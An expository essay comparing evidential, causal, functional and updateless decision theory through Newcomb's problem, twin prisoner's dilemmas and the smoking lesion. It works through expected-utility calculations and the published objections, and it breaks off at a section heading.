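# Evidential Decision Theory against Updateless and Functional Decision Theory in Extreme Cases

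## The three theories and what makes a case extreme

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between acts, given what it believes and what it wants. Most decision theories hold that the agent should maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of $30, so an agent who values money in proportion to its amount prefers the ticket to a sure $25. Writers on the subject usually use dollars to represent utility.

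The theories disagree about which probabilities to use in the average. An act can cause an outcome or merely be a sign of it, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B ∣ A), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that A is true. It is higher than the probability of B alone whenever A is evidence for B, whether or not A causes B.

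Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses conditional probabilities. The agent considers how good things would probably be if it learned, given what it already knows, that it had performed a certain act, and it takes the act that would be the best news. *Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter by Titelbaum, credits the theory to Richard Jeffrey and presents it as an improvement on Leonard Savage's earlier system because it also applies when the state of the world depends probabilistically on the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act causes. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent regards its choice as the output of a function that may be running in more than one place, and picks the output that would be best if every instance of the function gave it. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent picks a policy, a rule that assigns an act to each observation it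 might make ("take the umbrella if the forecast is for rain, otherwise leave it"). It picks the policy that is best by its prior beliefs, those it held before observing anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write EDT, CDT and FDT as versions of one formula:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the utility of an outcome. The theories disagree only about how to interpret the "if". Yudkowsky and Soares take this view from the philosopher James Joyce, who held that evidential and causal theorists agree about how to value prospects and differ only over the "epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate an act.

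### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. Let q be the predictor's accuracy, defined as the probability the agent assigns to a correct forecast given either act.

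For an EDT agent, taking one box is evidence, of strength q, that the million is there. Taking both means that the million is there only if the predictor erred:

EU(one box) = q × $1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000,000

The one-box figure is larger when 2,000,000q exceeds 1,001,000, or q exceeds 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. With a 99% accurate predictor, the two figures are $990,000 and $11,000. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) gives the general condition that the accuracy must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. Lewis also allows the predictor to be better at spotting one kind of choice than the other, in which case the average of the two accuracies must exceed that threshold.

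A CDT agent reasons that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and that nothing it does now can change that. Write p for its probability that the million is there. This p is the same for both acts:

EU(one box) = p × $1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p, and the comparison does not depend on the accuracy q. Lewis, a two-boxer himself, thought it rational to take the thousand "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be."

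FDT agents take one box mainly because the forecast depends on what their decision function outputs, rather than because one-boxing is good news. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to display 7336, but someone who imagines the sum coming out differently should imagine the change on both calculators, provided that both work. A good predictor likewise contains a model of the agent's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the function's output and the forecast subjunctive dependence, also known as logical dependence. So when the FDT agent supposes that its function outputs "one box", it supposes that the forecast changes too, and the million is there with probability 0.99. When it supposes the output "both boxes", the probability is 0.01. The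 expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000.

A fixed function has only one output for a given input, so at least one of the agent's two suppositions is logically impossible, as 6288 + 1048 = 7337 is. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of how to evaluate counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this as the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although that supposition may well be a contradiction.

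UDT gives the same answer more simply. In the standard problem, the agent observes nothing that bears on the contents of the opaque box, so it effectively has two policies, taking one box or taking both. Its prior beliefs link the million to the policy of taking one.

### Where UDT and FDT came from

UDT is older than FDT. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, it took shape on LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009. That March, Vladimir Nesov posted a problem called "counterfactual mugging", in which you have lost a coin toss and must decide whether to pay. Had you won, a predictor that expected you to pay after a loss would have rewarded you. *Updateless Decision Theory*, LessWrong's reference entry, explains why this was difficult for the existing theories. CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay when asked after the toss, even though they would have seen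 the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

Five months later, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) proposed a design that readers later named UDT. The agent is a program that knows its own source code, S. It receives a string X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is also a program, or a list of candidate programs if the agent is unsure which world it lives in, and the world-program calls S at some point in its run. For each possible Y, the agent works out how the world-programs would run if S returned Y on input X. This includes the runs of any other program that is logically equivalent to S, such as a faithful simulation inside a predictor. The agent then returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

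The theory is "updateless" because the agent never discards the worlds that X has shown not to be actual. The agent can ignore a world if S never receives X there and nothing there depends on what S would do with X, since that world makes no difference to the comparison. This reproduces ordinary learning from evidence. But if a predictor in that world has simulated S on input X, the world still counts, even though the agent knows from seeing X that it is not in that world. Dai left open how a program should assign probabilities to logical facts it has not yet worked out, and assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies them.

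Dai's first version chooses an output for the input at hand. In February 2010 Dai published a revision that optimises the whole strategy, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, puts it into a formula. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E runs over the possible histories of the worlds it cares about and M(f, E) is the weight its mathematical intuition gives to history E if it implements f. It finds the best mapping, f*, before it has received any input. When X arrives it looks up f*(X) and returns that.

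FDT developed from "timeless decision theory", which Yudkowsky proposed in 2010. The *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021) notes that this theory gave way to FDT and UDT because it failed on problems like counterfactual mugging. The 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out FDT for academic philosophers and named Dai among several forerunners. FDT's formalism comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Pearl's "do" operation sets one variable by hand, cuts the arrows leading into it, and recalculates everything downstream. A CDT agent performs this operation on the variable for its physical act, while an FDT agent performs it on a variable for the output of its decision function, in a graph whose arrows stand for logical as well as causal dependence.

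Dai's agent therefore gets its hypotheticals from an unspecified intuition about mathematics, while the FDT agent gets them from surgery on a graph that somebody must supply. The other difference is that under the published FDT equation the agent selects one act for the observation it actually has, while under the revised UDT it selects a complete policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer the policy version, and that the choice doesn't matter for the problems in their paper but does for some problems with several agents.

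### Two questions in one

EDT and FDT differ on two questions. The first is whether to condition on the choice or to trace what depends on it logically. The second is whether to update on one's observations before ranking the options. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates these questions and arrives at six theories.

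They use a causal graph in which every variable has an extra parent, called its mechanism, which determines how that variable responds to the others. The mechanism of the agent's decision is the agent's policy. In their graph of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the policy to the mechanism of the prediction, because the predictor bases its prediction on what the agent is disposed to do. D is the act, π is the policy, "obs" is what the agent has observed, and E[U ∣ ...] is expected utility given whatever follows the bar.

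| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | E[U ∣ D, obs] | E[U ∣ do(D), obs], in a graph of physical causes | E[U ∣ do(D), obs], in a graph that includes logical dependence |
| Updateless | E[U ∣ π] | E[U ∣ do(π)], in a graph of physical causes | E[U ∣ do(π)], in a graph that includes logical dependence |

In common use, "EDT" and "CDT" name the updateful evidential and causal theories in this grid, and "FDT" names the updateless functional one. MacDermott and colleagues simplify slightly here by treating FDT as choosing a whole policy. UDT is harder to place. They say Dai meant it to be evidential and updateless, but its intended notion of dependence appears to match FDT's, and they find the two theories hard to compare because neither is formally defined.

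They then work out what each theory implies in three problems: the standard Newcomb's problem, a variant in which the agent can see into both boxes before choosing, and a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical source code.

| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
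| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

The row for updateless CDT shows it taking one box, which may surprise readers who associate causal reasoning with two-boxing. The agent intervenes on its policy rather than its act, and the policy physically influences the forecast, so the agent has a causal reason to take one box. However, it has no causal influence over its twin.

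EDT matches updateful FDT in every column of the table, and updateless EDT matches FDT. The one disagreement between EDT and FDT in the table, over the transparent boxes, is therefore due to updating and not to the choice between conditioning and logical dependence. That choice matters in other problems. MacDermott and colleagues expect EDT and updateful FDT to disagree about a certain blackmail letter. They suggest that updateless EDT and FDT disagree only in problems such as the smoking lesion (a case where an act and a disease share a cause). Philosophers dispute whether those problems are well defined.

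Yudkowsky and Soares argue against conditioning with the case of an agent choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. Given that she takes the $1, she probably had a good reason, perhaps a strange man nearby who pays $1,000 for such bills. But if she were to take the $1 as things stand, she would be $99 poorer, and they think this second thought should guide her. A defender of EDT can answer that the agent conditions on all she knows, so if she knows there is no such man, taking the $1 is not evidence of one. The functional approach has a problem of evidence, which MacDermott and colleagues explain. One can estimate the probabilities EDT needs by watching similar agents choose, and those CDT needs by assigning acts to agents at random, as in a drug trial. But no one has described an observation or experiment that would reveal logical dependence, even in principle. MacDermott and colleagues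 therefore judge updateless EDT "probably an adequate substitute for FDT."

An agent can evaluate a choice ex ante, before an observation, or ex post, after it. If it updates on the observation, it may reject ex post a choice it would have committed to ex ante. Not updating avoids this conflict, but the agent must then sometimes accept a loss it can see for the sake of possibilities it knows did not happen.

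### "Why ain'cha rich?"

A common argument for one-boxing is that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Everyone can see this in advance, so one-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if two-boxing is the smart choice.

The best-known answer is Lewis's, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argues that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, and "the riches were reserved for the irrational." He quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper's moral that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded. In *Riches and Rationality*, a more recent paper, a two-boxer named Chloe makes the same complaint to her wealthier rival Erica, saying the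 comparison is unfair because "you had more money in front of you!"

Lewis did not think his answer should persuade the other side, though people cite this less often. He asked whether a predictor could do to evidential reasoners what Newcomb's predictor does to causal ones, and reward whichever choice EDT condemns. If EDT condemned one-boxing, the predictor would leave a million for those it expected to one-box. One-boxing would then be excellent news, and so the right choice by EDT's standard, which contradicts the assumption that EDT condemns it. Starting from two-boxing leads to the same contradiction. An agent who expects one choice to be richly rewarded, and the other not, has sufficient reason by EDT's standard to make the rewarded choice, so an evidential reasoner need never concede that a predictor has foreseeably rewarded irrationality. Lewis called the result a standoff. *Richness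 and rationality* (2018) defends the same conclusion, that the argument does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

Advocates of FDT rely on the argument more heavily. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that one can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory. For example, a predictor might pay only agents who choose the alphabetically first act because it comes first. They call that unfair because it rewards the decision procedure rather than the choice. Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice it foresees, however the agent arrives at it, and any agent can collect the million by predictably taking one box. This argument rests on the view that one should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent who has it. The critical essay *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) identifies this view as the intuition driving their whole paper. It is a further question whether this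 is a standard for rational choice or only for deciding which procedure to install in an agent.

### Three kinds of extremity

EDT, FDT and UDT recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem when the predictor's accuracy is 0.99 and the prizes are of ordinary size. Cases where EDT disagrees with FDT or UDT tend to take some feature to an extreme, and that feature varies from case to case.

Some extreme cases make the predictor nearly perfect. Leslie (1991) observed that many people would take both boxes given the slightest chance of a wrong forecast, while others would see good grounds for taking one even if the predictor erred 15% of the time. Under EDT, the expected values change smoothly across this range. At 85% accuracy, one-boxing is worth $850,000 and two-boxing $151,000, and these values approach $1,000,000 and $1,000 as the error rate falls to zero. Near-perfection matters more once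 the agent can observe something that reveals a mistaken forecast. If a policy loses $10 million when the predictor errs, and it errs once in a billion predictions, an updateless agent counts the loss as one cent, because it multiplies the loss by the prior probability of ending up in that situation. An updateful agent that observes the error counts the full $10 million, and the gap between the two widens as the predictor improves.

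Other cases are extreme because of their stakes. In Newcomb's problem, the stakes enter through Lewis's ratio r, the visible sum divided by the possible prize. With $1,000 visible and a possible billion in the opaque box, EDT favours one-boxing once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5000005. With $900,000 visible and a possible million, the threshold is 0.95. A large enough prize can therefore make a weak correlation decisive. A large enough loss can also outweigh a tiny prior probability, so when a problem combines a minute error rate with an enormous loss, EDT's verdict depends on the ratio between the two.

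The remaining cases idealise the agent as reasoning without error, knowing its own desires completely, or being able to foresee its own choice. This affects EDT because a conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent who is certain it will take both boxes cannot calculate the expected utility of taking one. Their equation leaves out any act of probability zero, so the agent takes both. The same rule leads an agent in the same situation to take one box if it is certain it will do so. Lewis thought such descriptions illegitimate. He argued that someone who is still deliberating is not yet sure what he will do, and must be uncertain about his beliefs, his desires or the standard of rationality he will follow.

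## A prisoner's dilemma against a copy, and against someone merely similar

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The twin version matches an agent against a copy of herself. Yudkowsky and Soares put the agent and her twin in separate rooms with no means of communicating, and both know that they reason in the same way. The agent's payoffs are:

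| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent gets $1,000,000 if her twin cooperates, as she would from the full box in Newcomb's problem, and an extra $1,000 if she defects, whatever the twin does. A CDT agent therefore defects. Her twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000.

An EDT agent cooperates. Given that she cooperates, an exact copy will have cooperated too, and she gets $1,000,000. Given that she defects, she gets $1,000. An FDT agent compares the same two figures, but she gets them by treating her reasoning and her twin's as one function running in two rooms and asking what that function should output. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with the distinction between a type and its tokens (the word "banana" contains three tokens of one letter type, "a"). A CDT agent intervenes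 on a token, her own act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the type, the function both twins run. An EDT agent treats her choice as evidence about her twin's and does not intervene on either.

MacDermott and colleagues trace the difference to what it means to change the agent's policy. It could mean changing how the source code compiles only on her own machine, in which case the twin's policy stays the same and the two policies merely have a common cause. Or it could mean changing how the code compiles everywhere, in which case the twin's policy changes too. An FDT agent cooperates only on the second reading. An EDT agent cooperates on either, because her own act is evidence about the common cause, and so about the twin. Neither player observes anything before choosing, so updating makes no difference, and the dilemma tests only conditioning against logical dependence.

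It also assumes that the agent cares only about her own money. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz points out that an agent who cares about her twin as much as herself will also cooperate under CDT. With the payoffs above, cooperating raises the pair's total from $1,001,000 to $2,000,000 if the twin cooperates, and from $2,000 to $1,001,000 if the twin defects.

### Weakening the likeness

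Now let the other player be less than an exact copy. Write a for the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and b for the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent defects. For an EDT agent,

EU(cooperate) = a × $1,000,000

EU(defect) = b × $1,000,000 + $1,000

She cooperates whenever a exceeds b by more than 0.001, and she doesn't need to know what causes the gap. The table below applies this rule to four opponents. The 90% figure for a sibling is only an illustrative assumption.

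| Other player | Chance of the same choice | EDT: cooperate | EDT: defect | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | cooperate |
| Copy in another programming language | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | cooperate, if both programs compute the same function |
| Sibling | 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | depends on how far the sibling's reasoning depends on the same function |
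| Stranger | 80% | $800,000 | $201,000 | defect, if the correlation is merely statistical |

What an FDT agent should do depends on why the stranger's choices match hers, not just how often. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a pink calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo that happens to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Suppose the stranger's choices match the agent's in this way, perhaps because people of their generation tend to be trusting. The FDT agent then gives his cooperation the same probability under either output of her function, so defecting earns her $1,000 more. But if he is using the same reasoning as she is, his choice varies with hers and she should cooperate.

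She may not know which of these is true. Let c be her probability that the stranger's choice would follow her function's output exactly, and suppose that otherwise it is independent. Cooperating gains her $999,000 in the first case and loses her $1,000 in the second, so its expected advantage is

999,000c − 1,000(1 − c) = 1,000,000c − 1,000

dollars, which is positive once c exceeds 0.001. At these payoffs, then, an FDT agent can be very unsure about logical dependence and still know what to do. Her difficulty is more serious if there is no fact for her to be unsure about.

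### The impossible supposition

A June 2026 essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, argues that there is no fact about whether a merely similar algorithm's output would change if the agent's own did. An FDT agent who evaluates a counterpossible has to say which other mathematical truths would fail along with the one she supposes false. The author asks whether his brother's algorithm, or that of an almost exact copy of himself, would change if his own did, and sees nothing that could settle the answer. A footnote exempts algorithms whose outputs correlate perfectly, such as an exact copy's. The objection still covers most versions of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor models the agent well but not exactly and so runs a different function from hers. On the essay's view, FDT gives no advice in those cases.

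The philosopher William MacAskill had made a similar complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. He ends up with either a world without atoms or electrons, because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, or one in which every mathematical statement is true, because a contradiction implies everything. An FDT agent wondering whether to take the second box is not supposed to imagine either world.

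Schwarz observes that when mathematicians assume something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT agents supposed impossible things in that way, they could conclude both that two-boxing would leave the opaque box empty and that it would leave a million in it. He adds that the agent's revised beliefs would no longer obey the probability calculus, since she would remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while denying something they entail. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a theorem of James Joyce's that assumes coherent probabilities. If FDT in fact outputs B in one problem and B′ in another, it is also unclear whether the agent can suppose a different output in the first while holding B′ fixed in the second. If she can't, she may have to choose an act because of the advantages of some other act in a quite different problem.

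Schwarz thinks the supposition also reaches too far because it concerns what FDT recommends to everyone. He describes a man who is certain that having children would make him miserable and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. So under FDT he has children and ends up worse off than a CDT agent would. A commenter replied that the father must have had the same reason, and the grandfather too, so the story requires an endless line of miserable ancestors. Schwarz answered that he did not mean the father's choice was certain to match the son's. Part of the oddity comes from updatelessness, since the man already knows that he exists. But the father enters the calculation only because FDT treats him as running the same decision function as his son.

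Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an FDT agent doesn't need a general theory of impossible suppositions. She only has to answer questions such as how this predictor's forecast would change if her function had a different output, which people seem to do fairly well. But people may be doing this by estimating ordinary conditional probabilities, in which case their success isn't evidence that they can track logical dependence.

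The agent might avoid the impossibility by supposing that she uses a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares find that the problem then recurs in the predictor's response. The predictor modelled her actual function, so she would have to imagine the predictor responding as if that function behaved like the new one. Schwarz proposes that she instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". This claim is contingent, since some possible agents choose A, and he can't see why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't use it. Whether it leads her to cooperate with a twin depends on what she may infer from it about the twin. If she may infer whatever her being that kind of agent is evidence for, she is reasoning as an evidential decision theorist does.

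### Predictors that do not simulate

A predictor can forecast a choice without modelling how the agent reasons. The June essay describes a gene that correlates strongly with two-boxing, and a predictor who looks only at whether the agent has it. Suppose this method is right 99% of the time and the agent doesn't know whether she has the gene. For an EDT agent, this is the same as the standard problem: one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000, and two-boxing $11,000. An FDT agent reasons that she would have the same gene whatever her decision function output, so she takes both boxes.

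MacAskill thinks that most ways of forecasting resemble the gene. For example, the predictor might rely on a tendency of Scots to one-box and the English to two-box, or on how the agent has chosen before. Since a Newcomb problem needs only a barely reliable predictor, he concludes that FDT recommends two-boxing in the great majority of them, even though one-boxing was supposed to motivate FDT. Abram Demski, a researcher sympathetic to FDT, suggested that its defenders could accept this conclusion. MacAskill answered that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

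However, his example of the Scots is weaker than it looks, because an agent normally knows whether she is Scottish. If the predictor goes by nationality alone, then once she takes her own nationality into account, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, and an EDT agent takes both boxes too. The same holds for a predictor who relies on a record of past choices that the agent remembers. The two theories recommend different choices only when the predictor uses something hidden from the agent, such as the gene.

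MacAskill's other objection is that FDT's recommendations change too abruptly. Suppose a physical process both inclines people to one-box and puts money in their boxes. The choice and the money are merely correlated, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. Now suppose the process fills the box through a person, who observes it, figures out what it will make the agent do, and puts in money accordingly. That person is a predictor, so presumably the FDT agent should now take one box. MacAskill imagines a series of cases in between, in which the person understands less and less of what he is doing, or the process itself gradually becomes more like an agent. At some point a tiny physical change must reverse FDT's recommendation, even if the forecast stays equally reliable throughout. With 99% accuracy, the FDT agent counts one-boxing as $979,000 better than two-boxing if there is a predictor, and $1,000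 worse if there is only a correlation.

EDT's advice also reverses when accuracy passes 0.5005, but the two options are worth almost the same there, so the exact threshold matters little. The same could be true of FDT if logical dependence came in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares do say that the dependence weakens without disappearing when the predictor's model is imperfect. The values would then shift gradually along MacAskill's series, as they do with c in the calculation above, and the advice would reverse where the options were equally good. This seems a fair answer in principle, but it requires a measure of how much one process depends logically on another, and nobody has supplied one.

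### When are two algorithms the same?

FDT also needs a way to tell whether two physical systems compute the same function. MacAskill argues that no fact settles this either. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the negative of the ordinary one's answer. But if the foreigners write positive numbers with a minus sign, the two machines compute the same thing in different notations. Nothing inside the machines determines which description is correct. Likewise, a predictor's simulation would count as the agent's algorithm under one interpretation of its symbols but not under another.

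A reader of the June essay replied with David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation. Chalmers describes a computation as a set of parts that can each be in various states, with rules for how those states change. A physical system implements the computation if its parts correspond to these parts and their causal relations follow the rules for every state and input, including those that never occur. The reader argued that, by this standard, the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. The requirement about inputs that never occur also rules out many accidental matches, in which a process happens to run through the right sequence of states once.

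MacAskill anticipated this type of answer. Most accounts of computation, he says, imply that a single physical process runs a great many algorithms at once. If some part of the American economy had the same structure as an FDT agent's reasoning, she would have to suppose that the economy changed along with her choice. A defender could accept this and argue that anything with the full causal structure of her reasoning is a copy of it and should count. The example would then be strange but harmless, since such a match is extremely improbable. Chalmers's account helps less with the sibling, who plainly runs a different algorithm, because a test for sameness can't determine how far one algorithm's output would vary with another's.

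Some defenders of FDT use proofs to avoid the question of sameness. Suppose the twin's program is a translation of the agent's into another programming language. The agent first assumes that her program outputs "cooperate" on her input. She can prove that the translation never changes a program's behaviour, so she concludes that her twin cooperates too. If she assumes "defect" instead, she derives mutual defection. She cooperates because mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000 and mutual defection pays $1,000. If her twin is in a blue room and she is in a red one, she also has to prove that swapping the colours makes no difference to the reasoning. The same method works for the foreign calculator, because she can work out one display from what she proves about the other.

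This method works for the second opponent in the table, but no theorem connects a person's decision with her brother's, let alone with a stranger's. Accepting good evidence instead of proof would extend the method to siblings and strangers, but the agent would then be relying on correlation again. The method also needs an agent who doesn't yet know what she will choose.

The June essay raises a further puzzle, in which the other player has been psychologically identical to the agent until now and has in fact defected. Defecting seems the best reply. But if the agent defects, the two have been running the same algorithm, which was a reason to cooperate. If she cooperates, they were running different ones, which was a reason to defect. This is a problem for a version of FDT that says what the agent has most reason to do given all the facts. It is less of a problem for FDT as advice to an agent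 who doesn't know what the other player did, since she can only compare the outcomes she would expect from each output.

Defenders of FDT also say that critics hold it to a standard that causal theories fail. Pearl explains interventions in causal terms, so his account doesn't reduce causation to anything simpler, and Lewis's account relies on judging which possible worlds are most like the actual one. Yudkowsky and Soares are more cautious, and call inferring logical dependence from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem in their theory. Causal theorists can at least learn from drug trials without agreeing on what causation is. The comparison with causal theories also doesn't help defend FDT against EDT, whose agents don't need a graph.

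Demski made a different defence in his comments on MacAskill's critique. He said FDT was meant as an umbrella term and was vague partly by design. He considered UDT the clearer theory, at least for single-player games. He conceded that this leaves out games with several players and uncertainty about logical facts. A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy involves both.

### Replacing the impossible supposition with a probability

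Most of these difficulties would go away if the agent could condition on her function's output. She would ask what to expect given that her function outputs "cooperate", rather than what would happen if it did. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this in a footnote as a hope that some functional decision theorists hold, and call it an "evidential version of FDT". They say it lacks a definition of conditional probability that works when the condition is a false logical sentence.

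*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* objects that the amended theory is just updateless EDT. When the predictor reads a gene, learning that one's algorithm one-boxes is evidence that one lacks the gene, and so that the million is there. The amended agent therefore takes one box, where an FDT agent was supposed to take two. One could try to block this by letting the agent's supposition affect only what other algorithms do, since a gene is not an algorithm. The essay answers with a case in which an algorithm checks for a lesion and, if it finds one, damages the person's health and makes them more likely to smoke. Because this is an algorithm, the agent has to take its output into account, and she gives up smoking for no benefit to her health.

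MacDermott and colleagues give a reason to think the collapse is real. An agent can imagine controlling either her own act here and now or the output of an algorithm that runs in many places. In a theory based on interventions, these are different variables with different effects. In a theory based on evidence, they appear to be equivalent, because her decision is evidence about what similar agents decide, and vice versa. An agent who follows such a theory therefore gains nothing by conditioning on the algorithm rather than on her own policy.

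The collapse is also less of a problem for FDT than the essay suggests. A gene can influence which program an agent runs, but not what a given program outputs. If the agent knows her program completely, she should learn nothing more about her genes by working out its output, so she can take both boxes from the predictor who reads her genes. An updateless EDT agent with the same self-knowledge would also take both boxes. The amended theory departs from FDT's intended advice only when the agent doesn't fully know how she works, so that her choice is still evidence about a hidden cause.

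MacDermott and colleagues accordingly regard this as a recommendation, although the essay presents it as a refutation. They think updateless EDT can probably replace FDT, both for making decisions and for analysing the incentives of machine-learning systems. Someone who valued FDT for its commitments, such as leaving the $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent, would lose nothing by switching, but someone who valued it for separating predictors from mere correlations would lose the feature that distinguished it from EDT.

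### Many imperfect correlates

The stranger at 80% is only one agent, but a very large universe might contain enormous numbers of agents whose choices correlate slightly with one's own, and under EDT small correlations add up. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) uses this to argue that an altruist who is unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct should act on EDT, even if she thinks CDT considerably more likely. The paper holds that someone uncertain between theories should hedge by giving more weight to a theory under which more is at stake. For an altruist, correlated agents raise the stakes under EDT but not under CDT.

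Newcomb's problem can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose that the winnings go to charity and that the predictor is right only 50.1% of the time. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $501,000 and two-boxing $500,000, a difference of $1,000. Under CDT, two-boxing is better by the same $1,000. An altruist who gives CDT a 90% chance of being right would take both boxes. Now add N other people in distant places who face the same problem and also give their winnings to charity, and suppose that her one-boxing makes each of them one percentage point more likely to one-box. The stakes under EDT become

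$1,000 × (1 + 0.01N)

while under CDT they remain $1,000, because she has no causal influence on the others. Weighting each theory's stakes by its probability, she should take one box when 0.1 × (1 + 0.01N) exceeds 0.9, that is, when N is more than 800. A selfish agent would have no such reason, since the money that distant people win is of no use to her.

One can resist the argument by rejecting hedging and acting on whichever theory seems most likely. MacAskill and colleagues themselves apply the hedging principle only where the agent's probabilities for the theories "aren't very different". Without some limit like this, even a tiny probability that EDT is right would settle the choice if N were large enough. The size of the effect is also hard to estimate. Some distant agents may tend to do the opposite of what she does, which counts against one-boxing, and others may spend their winnings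 on things she thinks worthless. If the universe is infinite, N has no finite value, and the totals that EDT compares may not have one either.

An FDT agent's reasons to cooperate can grow in the same way, but she counts only the agents whose outputs depend logically on her own. A large enough universe may contain many exact copies of her, all of whom count. It would contain far more agents who merely resemble her, but FDT lacks the measure of logical dependence needed to decide how much weight they get.

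## The smoking lesion and the agent who knows its own motives

In the smoking lesion problem, the agent's choice is evidence about her own body, and no predictor or other player is involved. When it became widely known in the 1950s that smokers had much higher rates of cancer, tobacco companies suggested the idea behind the problem, that a genetic disposition caused both the cancer and the desire to smoke. The companies expected people who believed this to carry on smoking, as Wolfgang Schwarz remarks in his textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, but EDT seems to tell them to stop.

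Yudkowsky and Soares use a version they credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which the common cause is a lesion in an artery. The lesion makes people love smoking, and 99% of those who have it develop fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% of those who don't. Smoking itself is harmless. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

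The verdict of EDT also depends on how strongly smoking indicates the lesion. Suppose, for illustration, that a population of 1,600 people divides as follows:

| | With the lesion | Without the lesion | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 640 | 160 | 80% |
| Abstainers | 160 | 640 | 20% |

An EDT agent who regards herself as a typical member of this population gives herself a 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.206 chance of escaping cancer if she smokes, and a 0.794 chance if she abstains. So

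EU(smoke) = 0.206 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $207,000

EU(abstain) = 0.794 × $1,000,000 = $794,000

and she abstains. A CDT agent knows that smoking can't give her the lesion, so she uses the same probability of escaping cancer for both acts. Half the population has the lesion, which makes that probability 0.5, and smoking comes out ahead by $501,000 to $500,000. An FDT agent gets the same figures. The lesion doesn't contain a model of her decision function, so she supposes that it would be there, or not, whatever the function's output.

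### Why the case counts against EDT

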